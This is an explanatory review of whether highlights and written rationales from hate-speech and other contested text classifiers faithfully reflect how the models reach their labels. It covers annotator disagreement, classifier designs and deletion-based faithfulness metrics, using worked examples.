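# Faithfulness of model explanations for contested text classifications

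## Contested labels and what a faithful explanation is

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, an email filter marks messages as spam, and a news system files articles under sport or finance. Usually, people called annotators first read and label thousands of texts. A program called a classifier then adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. After that, it can label new texts.

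Many classifiers output only a label. Others add a rationale, meaning the stated grounds for the label, by highlighting words in the text or writing a sentence or two. A moderator can learn from a rationale why a post was labeled "hateful" only if the rationale describes what actually produced the label. Researchers call this property faithfulness. It is hard to check in any classification task, and especially in contested classification, where informed readers reasonably disagree about the label itself.

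### Where annotators disagree

Hate speech is the most studied case. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab and paid crowd workers to label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. Three workers labelled every post, and the majority decided. On 919 posts all three chose different labels, and the researchers left those out of their analysis. Where the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that could justify it, on average between five and six words per post. (The team tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but could not always do so, which means that some highlights come from someone who never chose a label for that post.)

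The usual measure of how far annotators agree is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among the annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. (Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46 for the labels, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.) An alpha of 0.42 means the annotators disagree 58% as much as they would if the labels were random. This reflects the dataset more than hate speech in general. On a Brazilian Portuguese dataset where two experts decided only whether a comment was offensive, the corresponding alphas were 0.75 and 0.62.

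Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators split on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. In the test set, they split on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, compared with 35.5% of those labelled normal. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, no annotator voted "normal"; they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. These annotators seem to have had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

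Stance detection asks whether the author of a text is for a given target, against it, or neither. For *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. All three agreed on 62.95% of the tweets. About two thirds of the disagreements were between "none" and one of the two sides, so annotators disagreed more often about whether a tweet took a side clearly enough to count than about which side it took.

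In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate disagreement about news bias by training their annotators. These were master's students who worked from detailed guidelines, met weekly at first to compare labels, and had to defend their choices. They judged whether a sentence was biased through its choice of words. On 1,700 sentences, eight of them reached an alpha of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for crowd workers on the same sentences. Training therefore helped considerably but left most of the disagreement in place. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three experienced researchers who marked single words did only a little better, reaching 0.47. In one sentence about the anti-abortion movement, one researcher marked "on abortion rights", while the other two marked "greatest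 legal triumph".

Some of this disagreement is error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement to the text, the design of the task and the annotators, and cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) formally separates what an annotator believes the right label is from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. When three annotators split on a post, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether they disagree about the right label or someone made an error.

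### From votes to labels

An invented post will serve as the running example:

> This was a lovely street before the refugee families moved in.

Suppose three annotators read the post and none of them misreads it. Annotator A calls it hateful because it blames a group of people for making a place worse. Annotator B also calls it hateful, but because B reads it as a wish that the families would leave. Annotator C calls it not hateful because it contains no insult or threat, and people do miss the street they used to know.

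Majority voting labels the post "hateful" in the training data, the same label it gives a post full of slurs on which all three agreed. This discards C's vote and any sign of a dispute. A soft label preserves the disagreement by storing the vote shares, here 0.67 for hateful and 0.33 for not hateful.

Training on the majority label teaches the classifier something different from training on the soft label. Let p be the probability the classifier gives "hateful". Training lowers a penalty called cross-entropy. For the majority label, the penalty is −log p, which keeps falling as p rises, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. For the soft label, the penalty is −(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3, so a classifier that fits this label perfectly reproduces the annotators' split.

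Real classifiers do not fit perfectly, and the gains from soft labels have so far been uneven. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted for classification, on HateXplain with each kind of label. Both versions were about 80% accurate on the undisputed posts and about 58% accurate on the disputed ones. Soft labels lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it misclassified posts disputed between hateful and offensive. They conclude that soft labels fail to solve the problem, but accuracy is an odd measure here because it allows only one right answer per post and gives no credit for predicting a 2–1 split.

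Comparing the whole predicted distribution with the annotators' votes is fairer, but the results are still mixed. When Muscato and colleagues softened both the labels and the highlights, one training method's predictions on HateXplain moved closer to the annotators' split and another's moved slightly further away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that soft labels for sexism in Arabic comments improved the match on contested comments and worsened it on unanimous ones.

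Most studies nevertheless score classifiers against the majority label, often with macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of texts with that label that the classifier identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. This equal weighting matters when one label is rare. If 90 of 100 posts are not hateful, a classifier that labels every post "not hateful" has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.47, because its F1 is 0.95 for "not hateful" and 0 for "hateful".

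### Faithfulness and plausibility

Macro-F1 measures a model's labels but not its reasons for them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties of explanations that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

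Two imaginary classifiers both label the invented post hateful. The "blame classifier" responds to the claim that a group made the street worse. The "keyword classifier" labels any sentence containing the word "refugee" as hateful, including "Our street held a party for the refugee families," because the word appeared mostly in hateful posts in its training data.

| Classifier | Explanation shown to the reader | Plausible? | Faithful? |
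| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | "It blames refugee families for the street's decline." | Yes | Yes |
| Keyword | "It contains the word 'refugee'." | No | Yes |
| Keyword | "It blames refugee families for the street's decline." | Yes | No |
| Keyword | Highlights on "This" and "street" | No | No |

The table gives the same sentence about blame as the explanation for both classifiers, but it is faithful for only one of them. A reader who has only the post, the label and the explanation cannot tell which classifier was used. A moderator who trusts the sentence about blame will expect the street-party post to go through, but with the keyword classifier it will not. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending. The presence of the word "refugee" is a poor reason to call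 a post hateful, but it is the explanation that would lead someone to fix the keyword classifier.

Human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Papers still report such ratings. For example, Muscato and colleagues had five people rate highlights on forty HateXplain posts, including on a "faithfulness" scale for whether the highlighted words had likely influenced the prediction. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, those scores measure plausibility.

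Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model.

Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work on the model, and they rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests: that two models which always give the same outputs use the same process, that a model handles similar inputs by similar processes, and that each part of a text contributes to the label independently. They decline to endorse the third, which is the basis for deleting highlighted words to see whether the label changes. They also expect every explanation to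 fail somewhere, because it loses information by simplifying a large computation. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

Large language models add a complication because they can write their reasoning before the answer, in text called chain of thought. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an explanation that reflects how the model decided and one on which the decision causally depends. The decision can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes before the label. Even then, it may not, since a model may choose "hateful" whatever reasoning it writes first.

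Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether it mentions refugees, from a weighted sum of those numbers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it to choose the label.

Some papers, especially on summarisation, call an output "faithful" if it asserts nothing the input text does not support, which is different from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. "It blames refugee families for the street's decline" is a fair reading of the invented post whichever classifier produced it, but it is unfaithful in their sense when it comes from the keyword classifier. Conversely, if a classifier treats "refugee families" as an insult, an explanation that calls the phrase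 an insult misreads the post but describes the classifier correctly.

### Why disputed labels make explanations harder to check

If a classifier files an article about interest rates under sport, almost any reason it gives will sound wrong, which alerts the reader to the error. With the invented post, competent readers support each label, and both labels have plausible reasons. One can be justified by "It blames refugee families for the street's decline" and the other by "The writer misses the street as it was and insults nobody". A model that writes fluently can therefore justify whichever label it assigns, so a persuasive explanation is very weak evidence of how the model reached that label.

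Comparing the model's reasons with human reasons is also difficult because people who agree on a label often have different reasons for it, as A and B do. The best evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted annotators' written explanations into eight types of reasoning. Even when all four annotators chose the same label, their agreement on the type of reasoning was only 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

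The same person can also give different reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge a statement once against a text and once against a picture, then compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. These studies are not about hate speech, but it would be surprising if people reasoned more uniformly about hate.

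HateXplain itself offers a hint, though a shaky one. On posts disputed between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the words both had marked divided by the words either had marked. Pairs who chose the same label had an average overlap of 0.568. Pairs who chose different labels had 0.586, which is statistically no different, and some of them had marked exactly the same words. The authors take this to mean that annotators weigh the same evidence and come down on different sides. Perhaps so, but Mathew and colleagues describe asking for words that could justify the final label, and an outvoted annotator who followed that instruction would mark much the same words as everyone else. Either way, a highlight on "refugee families" leaves open what the reader made of the phrase. So a model whose highlights match an annotator's has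 shown plausibility to that annotator, and even that only in part. (Some researchers now train models on several annotators' highlights at once instead of a single merged set.)

A correct label does not guarantee a correct reason either. The keyword classifier, for example, gives the invented post the same label as the majority. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use the correct labels, because an explanation should describe the model's mistakes as accurately as its successes.

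On contested text, a label usually counts as "correct" because two out of three annotators chose it. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025), two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed the 597 HateXplain test posts where the model disagreed with the dataset's label. They judged the label problematic in 335 of them. Because they reviewed only these disagreements, the figure is weak evidence of HateXplain's overall error rate, and another pair of reviewers might well have judged the posts differently.

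## How classifiers are built to give a label alone or a label with reasons

A written reason can affect a classifier's label only if the classifier computes the reason before the label. Researchers mostly use seven designs, which differ in whether the reason can affect the label. Below, x is the text, y is the label, r is the reason, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives label y to text x.

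### Labels without reasons

The usual label-only classifier is an encoder, such as BERT, with a classification head. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Over a series of layers it updates every vector with information from the others through a mechanism called attention, which takes a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. A marker at the start of the text also has a vector, and in the last layer this vector, h, serves as a summary of the whole text. The head turns the summary into one score per label and the scores into probabilities:

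P(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. One pass through the network gives the label. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot conversations built this way, with three heads on one encoder. One head labels the user's request as harmful or not, another does the same for the chatbot's reply, and the third labels the reply as a refusal or not.

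Developers can add highlights to a classifier that gives only a label. Post-hoc methods score how much each word contributed to a finished prediction and highlight the top few. The highlights cannot have influenced the prediction, and they may not describe it accurately. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compared five of these methods. One uses the attention weights as scores, and another multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if that weight changed slightly.

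A generative language model can do the same job by writing the label as text. It produces one token at a time, each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, illustrate the format with a film review: the input is the word "sentiment:" followed by the review, and the target output is the word "negative". Training usually counts only errors in the output, so the model learns P(y | x), just as the encoder does. (Without a head of fixed size, it could in principle write a word that is not one of the labels.)

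### Reason first or label first

A generative model can also write a reason, either before the label or after it. The two orders correspond to two ways of splitting the probability of a reason and a label together:

Reason first: P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

Label first: P(r, y | x) = P(y | x) P(r | x, y)

In words, a reason-first model writes a reason from the text alone and then computes the label from the text and the reason. A label-first model computes the label from the text alone and then writes a reason from the text and the label. Both equations hold for any joint probability, so the difference that matters is which factor the model computes first.

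When the model writes the reason first, the reason becomes part of the input it uses to compute the label, so the reason can change the label. But P(y | x, r) may be the same for every r. For example, the model could write annotator C's argument about the invented post and still output "hateful" with the same probability as it would after writing annotator A's.

Na tested a filter that gives its reasoning before its label by having it write the reasoning several times for the same input and taking the majority label. This changed the label on only 5.08% of inputs, and Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a label the model has already chosen. That is plausible, but the result could also occur if the label depended on the reasoning and the reasoning nearly always supported the same label. Distinguishing between these explanations requires giving the model reasoning for the opposite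 label.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. It examined a model trained to reason through multiple-choice medical questions. Before the model wrote any reasoning, it gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, and the lowest probability during the reasoning averaged 0.49. The paper concludes that the model doesn't simply pick an answer and then add reasoning to it. However, the answer settled early, after an average of 1.69 steps in chains of up to 12.

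Even when the label depends on the reason, the reason can be unfaithful. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, point out that a model trained to write the explanation for the correct label must first infer that label. People also word their explanations differently for different labels, so the step that assigns the label may only need to recognise the wording. If the keyword classifier were rebuilt to write its reason before its label, the word "refugee" would trigger the sentence "It blames refugee families for the street's decline", and that sentence would trigger the label "hateful". Swapping the sentence for its opposite would change the label, so the label would depend on the reason, but the reason would not reveal that a keyword had triggered it.

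Kumar and Talukdar instead generate one explanation for every possible label and have a second model choose among them. For the invented post, one generator would produce an argument for "hateful" and another an argument for "not hateful". They built the method for natural language inference, but it suits contested text fairly well. If the second model scores each explanation separately, it has to use the explanations, because ignoring them would give every label the same score. But it could use an explanation only to identify which label it supports, then score that label from the original text. To discourage this, they added training examples that pair a text with an explanation for the right label taken from a different text, and trained the model to score the genuine explanation higher. They acknowledge that other shortcuts remain possible.

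On contested text, writing the reason first also affects what the label's probability means. The overall probability of a label is a sum over all the reasons the model might write:

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

Suppose two thirds of the possible reasons for the invented post argue that it is hateful, and the label always agrees with the reason. The overall probability of "hateful" is then 2/3, which matches the annotators' split. But each run gives only one reason and a label with a probability near 1, so a developer would have to run the model many times to discover that the post is disputed.

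When a model writes the label first, the reason cannot affect the label it accompanies. Narang and colleagues trained a model to output a label followed by a reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible", when the input starts with the word "explain". Without that word, the same model outputs only the label, which let them train on datasets where only some examples have explanations. Reasons can still affect labels through training, because learning to write them changes parameters the model also uses to compute labels. A label-first reason may be faithful, since the activations that produced the label are still available when the model writes the reason, but nothing in the design requires the model to use them.

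Training in either order also teaches the model to reproduce reasons that people or a larger model wrote. If the training data explains the invented post with the sentence about blame, the keyword classifier lowers its loss by writing that sentence and raises it by writing "It contains the word 'refugee'". The model therefore learns to give plausible reasons, which are faithful only if it happens to work the way they describe.

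### How long reasons crowd out the label

Generative training normally averages the cross-entropy loss over all output tokens. Let T_y be the number of label tokens and T_r the number of reason tokens, and let L_y and L_r be the average loss on each. The total is

L = [T_y / (T_y + T_r)] L_y + [T_r / (T_y + T_r)] L_r

With one label token and 99 reason tokens, this becomes

L = 0.01 L_y + 0.99 L_r

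The label gets 1% of the weight in the total loss. If training raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.9, the label's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.105, but the total loss falls by only 0.006. Lowering the average loss on the reason tokens from 1.500 to 1.494 would reduce the total by about as much, and a model can do that by predicting stock phrases slightly better.

The remedy is to average the two losses separately and then add them:

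L = L_y + L_r

The same improvement in the label now lowers the total by 0.588, and a longer reason no longer shrinks the label's share. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) introduced this version, which they call Align, in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They also tried unequal weights but got the best results with equal ones.

The 1% figure measures the label token's weight in the loss, not its share of what the model learns. Reason tokens may also teach the model something useful for labelling. In reason-first training, the reason may make the label easy to predict, so the label token would teach the model little about the original text even with a larger weight.

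### Separate tasks for labels and reasons

Align also separates the outputs themselves. The model learns to produce a label from the text and, as a different task, a reason from the text. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had developed this approach to train small models with the help of a large one. They prompted PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to write reasons for its answers, then trained much smaller T5 models on both tasks. A prefix on the input tells the small model which output to produce, and the loss is

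L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where λ sets the weight of the reasons. At run time, developers can ask for the label alone and never generate a reason.

The model computes the label's probability, P(y | x), in one run and the reason's, P(r | x), in the other. Neither output is part of the other's input, so neither can influence the other. The model could label the invented post "hateful" and, when asked for a reason, write that it insults nobody. Shared training makes such contradictions less likely, but agreement between the two outputs would not show that they came from the same process.

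A variant gives the classifier the reason as input during training. RAKSHAK, a toxicity classifier described in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026), is trained on messages paired with reasons written by a larger model. At run time it receives only the message, so the larger model is not needed. The paper acknowledges that the encoder's input during training therefore differs from its input at run time. A written reason often reveals the label, so the encoder might learn to rely on text that will later be missing.

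### Training attention to match human highlights

An encoder can produce highlights without generating text, because its attention weights assign a number to every token. Researchers train those weights to match the words that annotators marked. Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights for each post and rescaled them to add up to 1, as attention weights do. They penalised the difference between this target and the attention from the starting marker in BERT's final layer. For posts labelled normal, which had no highlights, the target spread attention evenly over all the words.

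*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a single attention head, one of the 144 parallel attention calculations in BERT's 12 layers. Its loss is

L = L_label + α L_attention

L_attention is the average squared difference between the attention weights and the highlights, where a marked word counts as 1 and any other word as 0. For example, if annotators marked both "refugee" and "families", the loss is lowest when each gets a weight of 0.5, because the weights must add up to 1. The loss applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful that have highlights. At run time, the words with the most attention become the rationale. *X-MuTeST* (2026) also begins with human highlights, but in a second stage it replaces them with targets from its own explanation method.

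This design connects the highlights to the label more closely than the separate tasks do, because the attention weights are used to compute the label. The connection is still loose, since information can also reach the label through the other 143 heads, which have no such constraint. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a deeper problem, which is that in the later layers the vector at each word's position already includes information from the rest of the text. Heavy attention at "refugee" may therefore pick up the whole claim about the street, and the highlight doesn't show whether the model used the word or the claim.

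*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports nearly the same results whichever attention head was trained, in any layer from 6 to 11. Muscato and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness. The results would also be similar if the label depended little on any particular head, in which case training one to match human highlights would mostly improve plausibility. They are careful to call attention a proxy for the model's explanation.

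### Selecting words before predicting

Select-then-predict models offer a firmer guarantee that the label depends on the words given as reasons. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor computes the label from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trained the two parts together from labels, without human highlights, and favoured short selections of consecutive words. *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models* (2018) applied the design to inappropriate comments.

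Joint training is awkward because a word is either in or out, and the usual method of making many tiny adjustments needs quantities that vary smoothly. Jain and colleagues avoid the difficulty by training the parts one after another, in a method called FRESH:

1. They train a model on full texts and use it to score the importance of each word, for example by its attention weights.
2. They extract the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
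3. They train a new classifier on the extracts alone.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the final classifier receives only the extract. If the extract from the invented post is "refugee families moved in", the word "lovely" cannot have affected the final classifier's computation.

That shows which words the predictor used, but not how it used them. A predictor given "refugee families moved in" might respond to a claim about newcomers or only to the word "refugee". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe another possibility, in which the selection works as a code. The selector could mark words near the start of hateful posts and near the end of others, and the predictor could learn to use the position and ignore the words. To check for such a signal, they trained another classifier on the pattern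 of highlights without the words. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, it matched the decisions of the 2016 design 69% of the time and those of FRESH 54% of the time. As they say, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern. The pattern could also exist because the words that reveal a reviewer's opinion appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

The selector can also determine the label from evidence that it leaves out of the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about Iran whose writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector responds to "Iran", which often appeared in negative reviews, but sends "disappointed" to the predictor. If it sends that word only when it has already classed a review as negative, the predictor learns to output "negative" whenever it receives the word. The highlighted word then accurately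 shows what the predictor used but misleads readers about how the whole system chose the label. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) also attributes the problem to the selector, which is itself a neural network that nobody can readily understand.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor labels the full text first and a selector then looks for words that support the label. The system checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. This guarantees that the selected words are enough to produce the label, but gives up the guarantee that no other words played a part.

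### Running costs

Designs that compute the label before any reason, or without one, are the cheapest to run when most posts need only a label.

| Design | Work before the label appears | Extra work to get a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder with a head | One pass | A post-hoc method |
| Generative, label only | One pass for a one-token label | A separate method |
| Reason first | One pass, then a step for each reason token | None |
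| Label first | One pass for a one-token label | A step for each reason token |
| Separate tasks | One pass for a one-token label | A second run |
| Attention trained on highlights | One pass | None |
| Select-then-predict | A selector pass, then a pass over the selected words | None |

Na estimates that a reason-first model needs at least (T + 1) × (size of the generative model / size of the encoder) times as much computation as an encoder, where T is the number of reason tokens. With 100 reason tokens and models of 1.24 billion and 395 million parameters, the result is over 300, which Na rounds down to about 100. The formula assumes the model processes the whole text again for each new token, but generative models usually store and reuse their earlier calculations. With a 500-token text and a 100-token reason, reuse would reduce the computation to roughly 1.2 times what the same model needs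 to process the text alone. The delay is harder to avoid, because the model must write the reason one token at a time before it can give a label.

A label-first model avoids that delay. *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare* (2024) notes that users can take the label from the first generated token. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) adds that a model trained to write its reason after the label can skip the reason at run time. A moderation service could then label every post and generate reasons only for the labels that users appeal. Those reasons would be written after the decision and might not describe how the model made it.

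## Testing highlighted words by deleting them or keeping only them

A highlight on "refugee families" implies that those two words contributed most to a classifier labeling the invented post hateful. A researcher can test this by deleting the two words, or everything except them, and running the classifier again. The test doesn't require human highlights or a correct label.

Some highlights are based on attention weights or gradients from inside the network. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, need only the classifier's outputs. They hide different combinations of words, record how the classifier's confidence changes, and estimate how much each word contributed. A large language model can also list the words it labels as most important.

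### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human highlights. Let R be the highlighted words and ŷ the label the classifier gave to the full text x:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the full post a 0.90 probability of being "hateful". Deleting the highlighted words, "refugee families", leaves "This was a lovely street before the moved in", and the probability falls to 0.35. Keeping only the highlighted words gives a probability of 0.82.

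comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the words were sufficient. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the words, which is odd if its prediction depended on them.

Both scores are good for the highlight, but they are not evidence that the classifier is good. Two words that insult nobody get 0.82 by themselves, as they would from the keyword classifier. The same highlight should have a worse sufficiency score with the blame classifier, since "refugee families" alone blames nobody.

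Longer highlights tend to score better, so researchers fix the length. Mathew and colleagues used the top five words of each post, and DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The starting confidence matters too, because a confidence of 0.50 cannot fall by 0.55. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) therefore divides the fall by the fall for a completely blank text. If a blank text gets 0.30 in the example, its fall is 0.60, and the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.55 / 0.60, or 0.92.

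Researchers still use both scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to large language models, with highlights from LIME and a version of SHAP. It uses 200 texts per dataset to save computation.

The two scores can rank highlights in opposite orders. Suppose a second highlight marks "before" and "refugee":

| Highlight | Confidence without it | Confidence with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
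| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "refugee", "families" | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| "before", "refugee" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The second highlight scores better on comprehensiveness and the first on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that neither score is wrong. A highlight can mean that the label depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it, and the highlight alone doesn't show which is meant. They would choose the score based on what the explanation is for. Their own example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In moderation, someone who wants to know what to change in a rejected post needs to know which words the label depends on, while a developer checking whether a classifier reacts to single words needs to know which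 words are enough to produce the label.

### Does deletion measure importance or oddness?

Nobody would post "This was a lovely street before the moved in", and the classifier's training data contained no sentences like it. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 may therefore be partly due to the broken grammar.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection most carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They concede that, for one trained classifier, the deletion certainly caused the fall. But they argue that people expect a highlight to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and on inputs unlike that data, its output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started with. In their extreme example, a classifier trained on single words is tested by replacing each word with a blank marker. Every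 explanation then relies on the classifier's prediction for the blank, which it learned nothing about from its data.

They also found that removing the same random words in different ways changed the results. On film reviews, overwriting the words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the blank marker. They then retrained BERT with extra copies of the training texts, each with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. Accuracy on full texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but comprehensiveness fell far more. For one way of finding highlights, it dropped on every dataset, in one case from 56 points to 32. The retrained model is a different model, so the oddness of texts with missing words may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to take the original 56 at face value.

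Retraining is an awkward remedy for contested text. It would turn the invented post into training examples such as "refugee families", labelled hateful, which would likely teach the classifier to rely on keywords. It also doesn't help someone auditing a classifier that is already in use.

Deleting random words damages the text too, so a simple check is to compare each highlight with random ones of the same length. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random highlights. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037 and random highlights 0.034, so attention highlights were barely better than random ones there. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides the score by the random result, so anything above 1 beats chance.

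Random highlights are an imperfect control because they often fall on words like "a", and deleting those usually does less damage than deleting a noun. Beating one random highlight is also a weak test. When Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights per text and kept the best, this method beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons with the same computing budget.

Zhao and Aletras's soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness randomly blank out part of each word's vector instead of deleting whole words. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score, and soft comprehensiveness keeps it with a probability of 1 minus that score. If "refugee" has an importance of 0.8 and "street" 0.1, soft sufficiency keeps about 614 of the 768 numbers BERT uses for "refugee" and 77 of those for "street". Both measures use every word's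 score, so researchers don't have to choose how many words to highlight.

To compare the versions, they checked how often each score rated a real method's highlights above random ones. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but chance alone would give 50%. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low rates. The highlights may also have been little better than random, but no one can check that without knowing the model's true reasons. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports soft scores alongside the ordinary ones because deleting words produces unnatural inputs, although a half-blanked vector is also unnatural.

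### Replacing words, and what it reveals about identity terms

Another reply is to replace the words with something fluent. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, did this for hate speech. They blanked out random sets of words and had a language model, GPT-2, fill each gap with a short phrase. From the classifier's labels on the rewritten texts they estimated two scores for each word:

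necessity = share of rewrites where replacing the word removes the "hateful" label

sufficiency = share of rewrites where the word stays, other words change, and the label remains "hateful"

Here a high sufficiency score means the word is sufficient, whereas a high score on DeYoung and colleagues' measure means the opposite. The estimates weight the rewrites by how many words changed. They trained the gap-filler only on text without hate or abuse, because otherwise it might have completed a sentence about Muslims with something hateful, and the classifier would have been correct to flag the result.

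In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because replacing it, as in "I hate oranges", leaves a sentence that is not hate speech. Its sufficiency should be low, because mentioning women is not in itself hateful. Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets and scored "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences built from templates. They then examined the classifiers' errors on other HateCheck sentences.

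Real classifiers can have the same fault as the keyword classifier. In one trained on Twitter posts, "women" had a sufficiency of 0.29 and "Muslims" 0.81. It wrongly flagged 2% of the neutral or positive sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. Of the six classifiers, the one with the lowest sufficiency for "Muslims", 0.41, also had the lowest error rate on those sentences, 22%. The two with a sufficiency of 0.88 had error rates of 82% and 96%.

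Low necessity pointed to a different fault, which was flagging insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both words, which was trained to detect abuse in general, flagged 37% of these insults, while the one with the highest necessity flagged none.

These results are harder to dismiss as oddness, because scores from one set of sentences predicted errors on another. SHAP and LIME scores were worse at predicting errors. Two of the abuse classifiers had almost the same average SHAP score for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but error rates of 78% and 22%. LIME gave the word an average score of about zero in a classifier that flagged 78% of harmless mentions. Six classifiers and two groups are a small sample, though the pattern for "Muslims" is clear.

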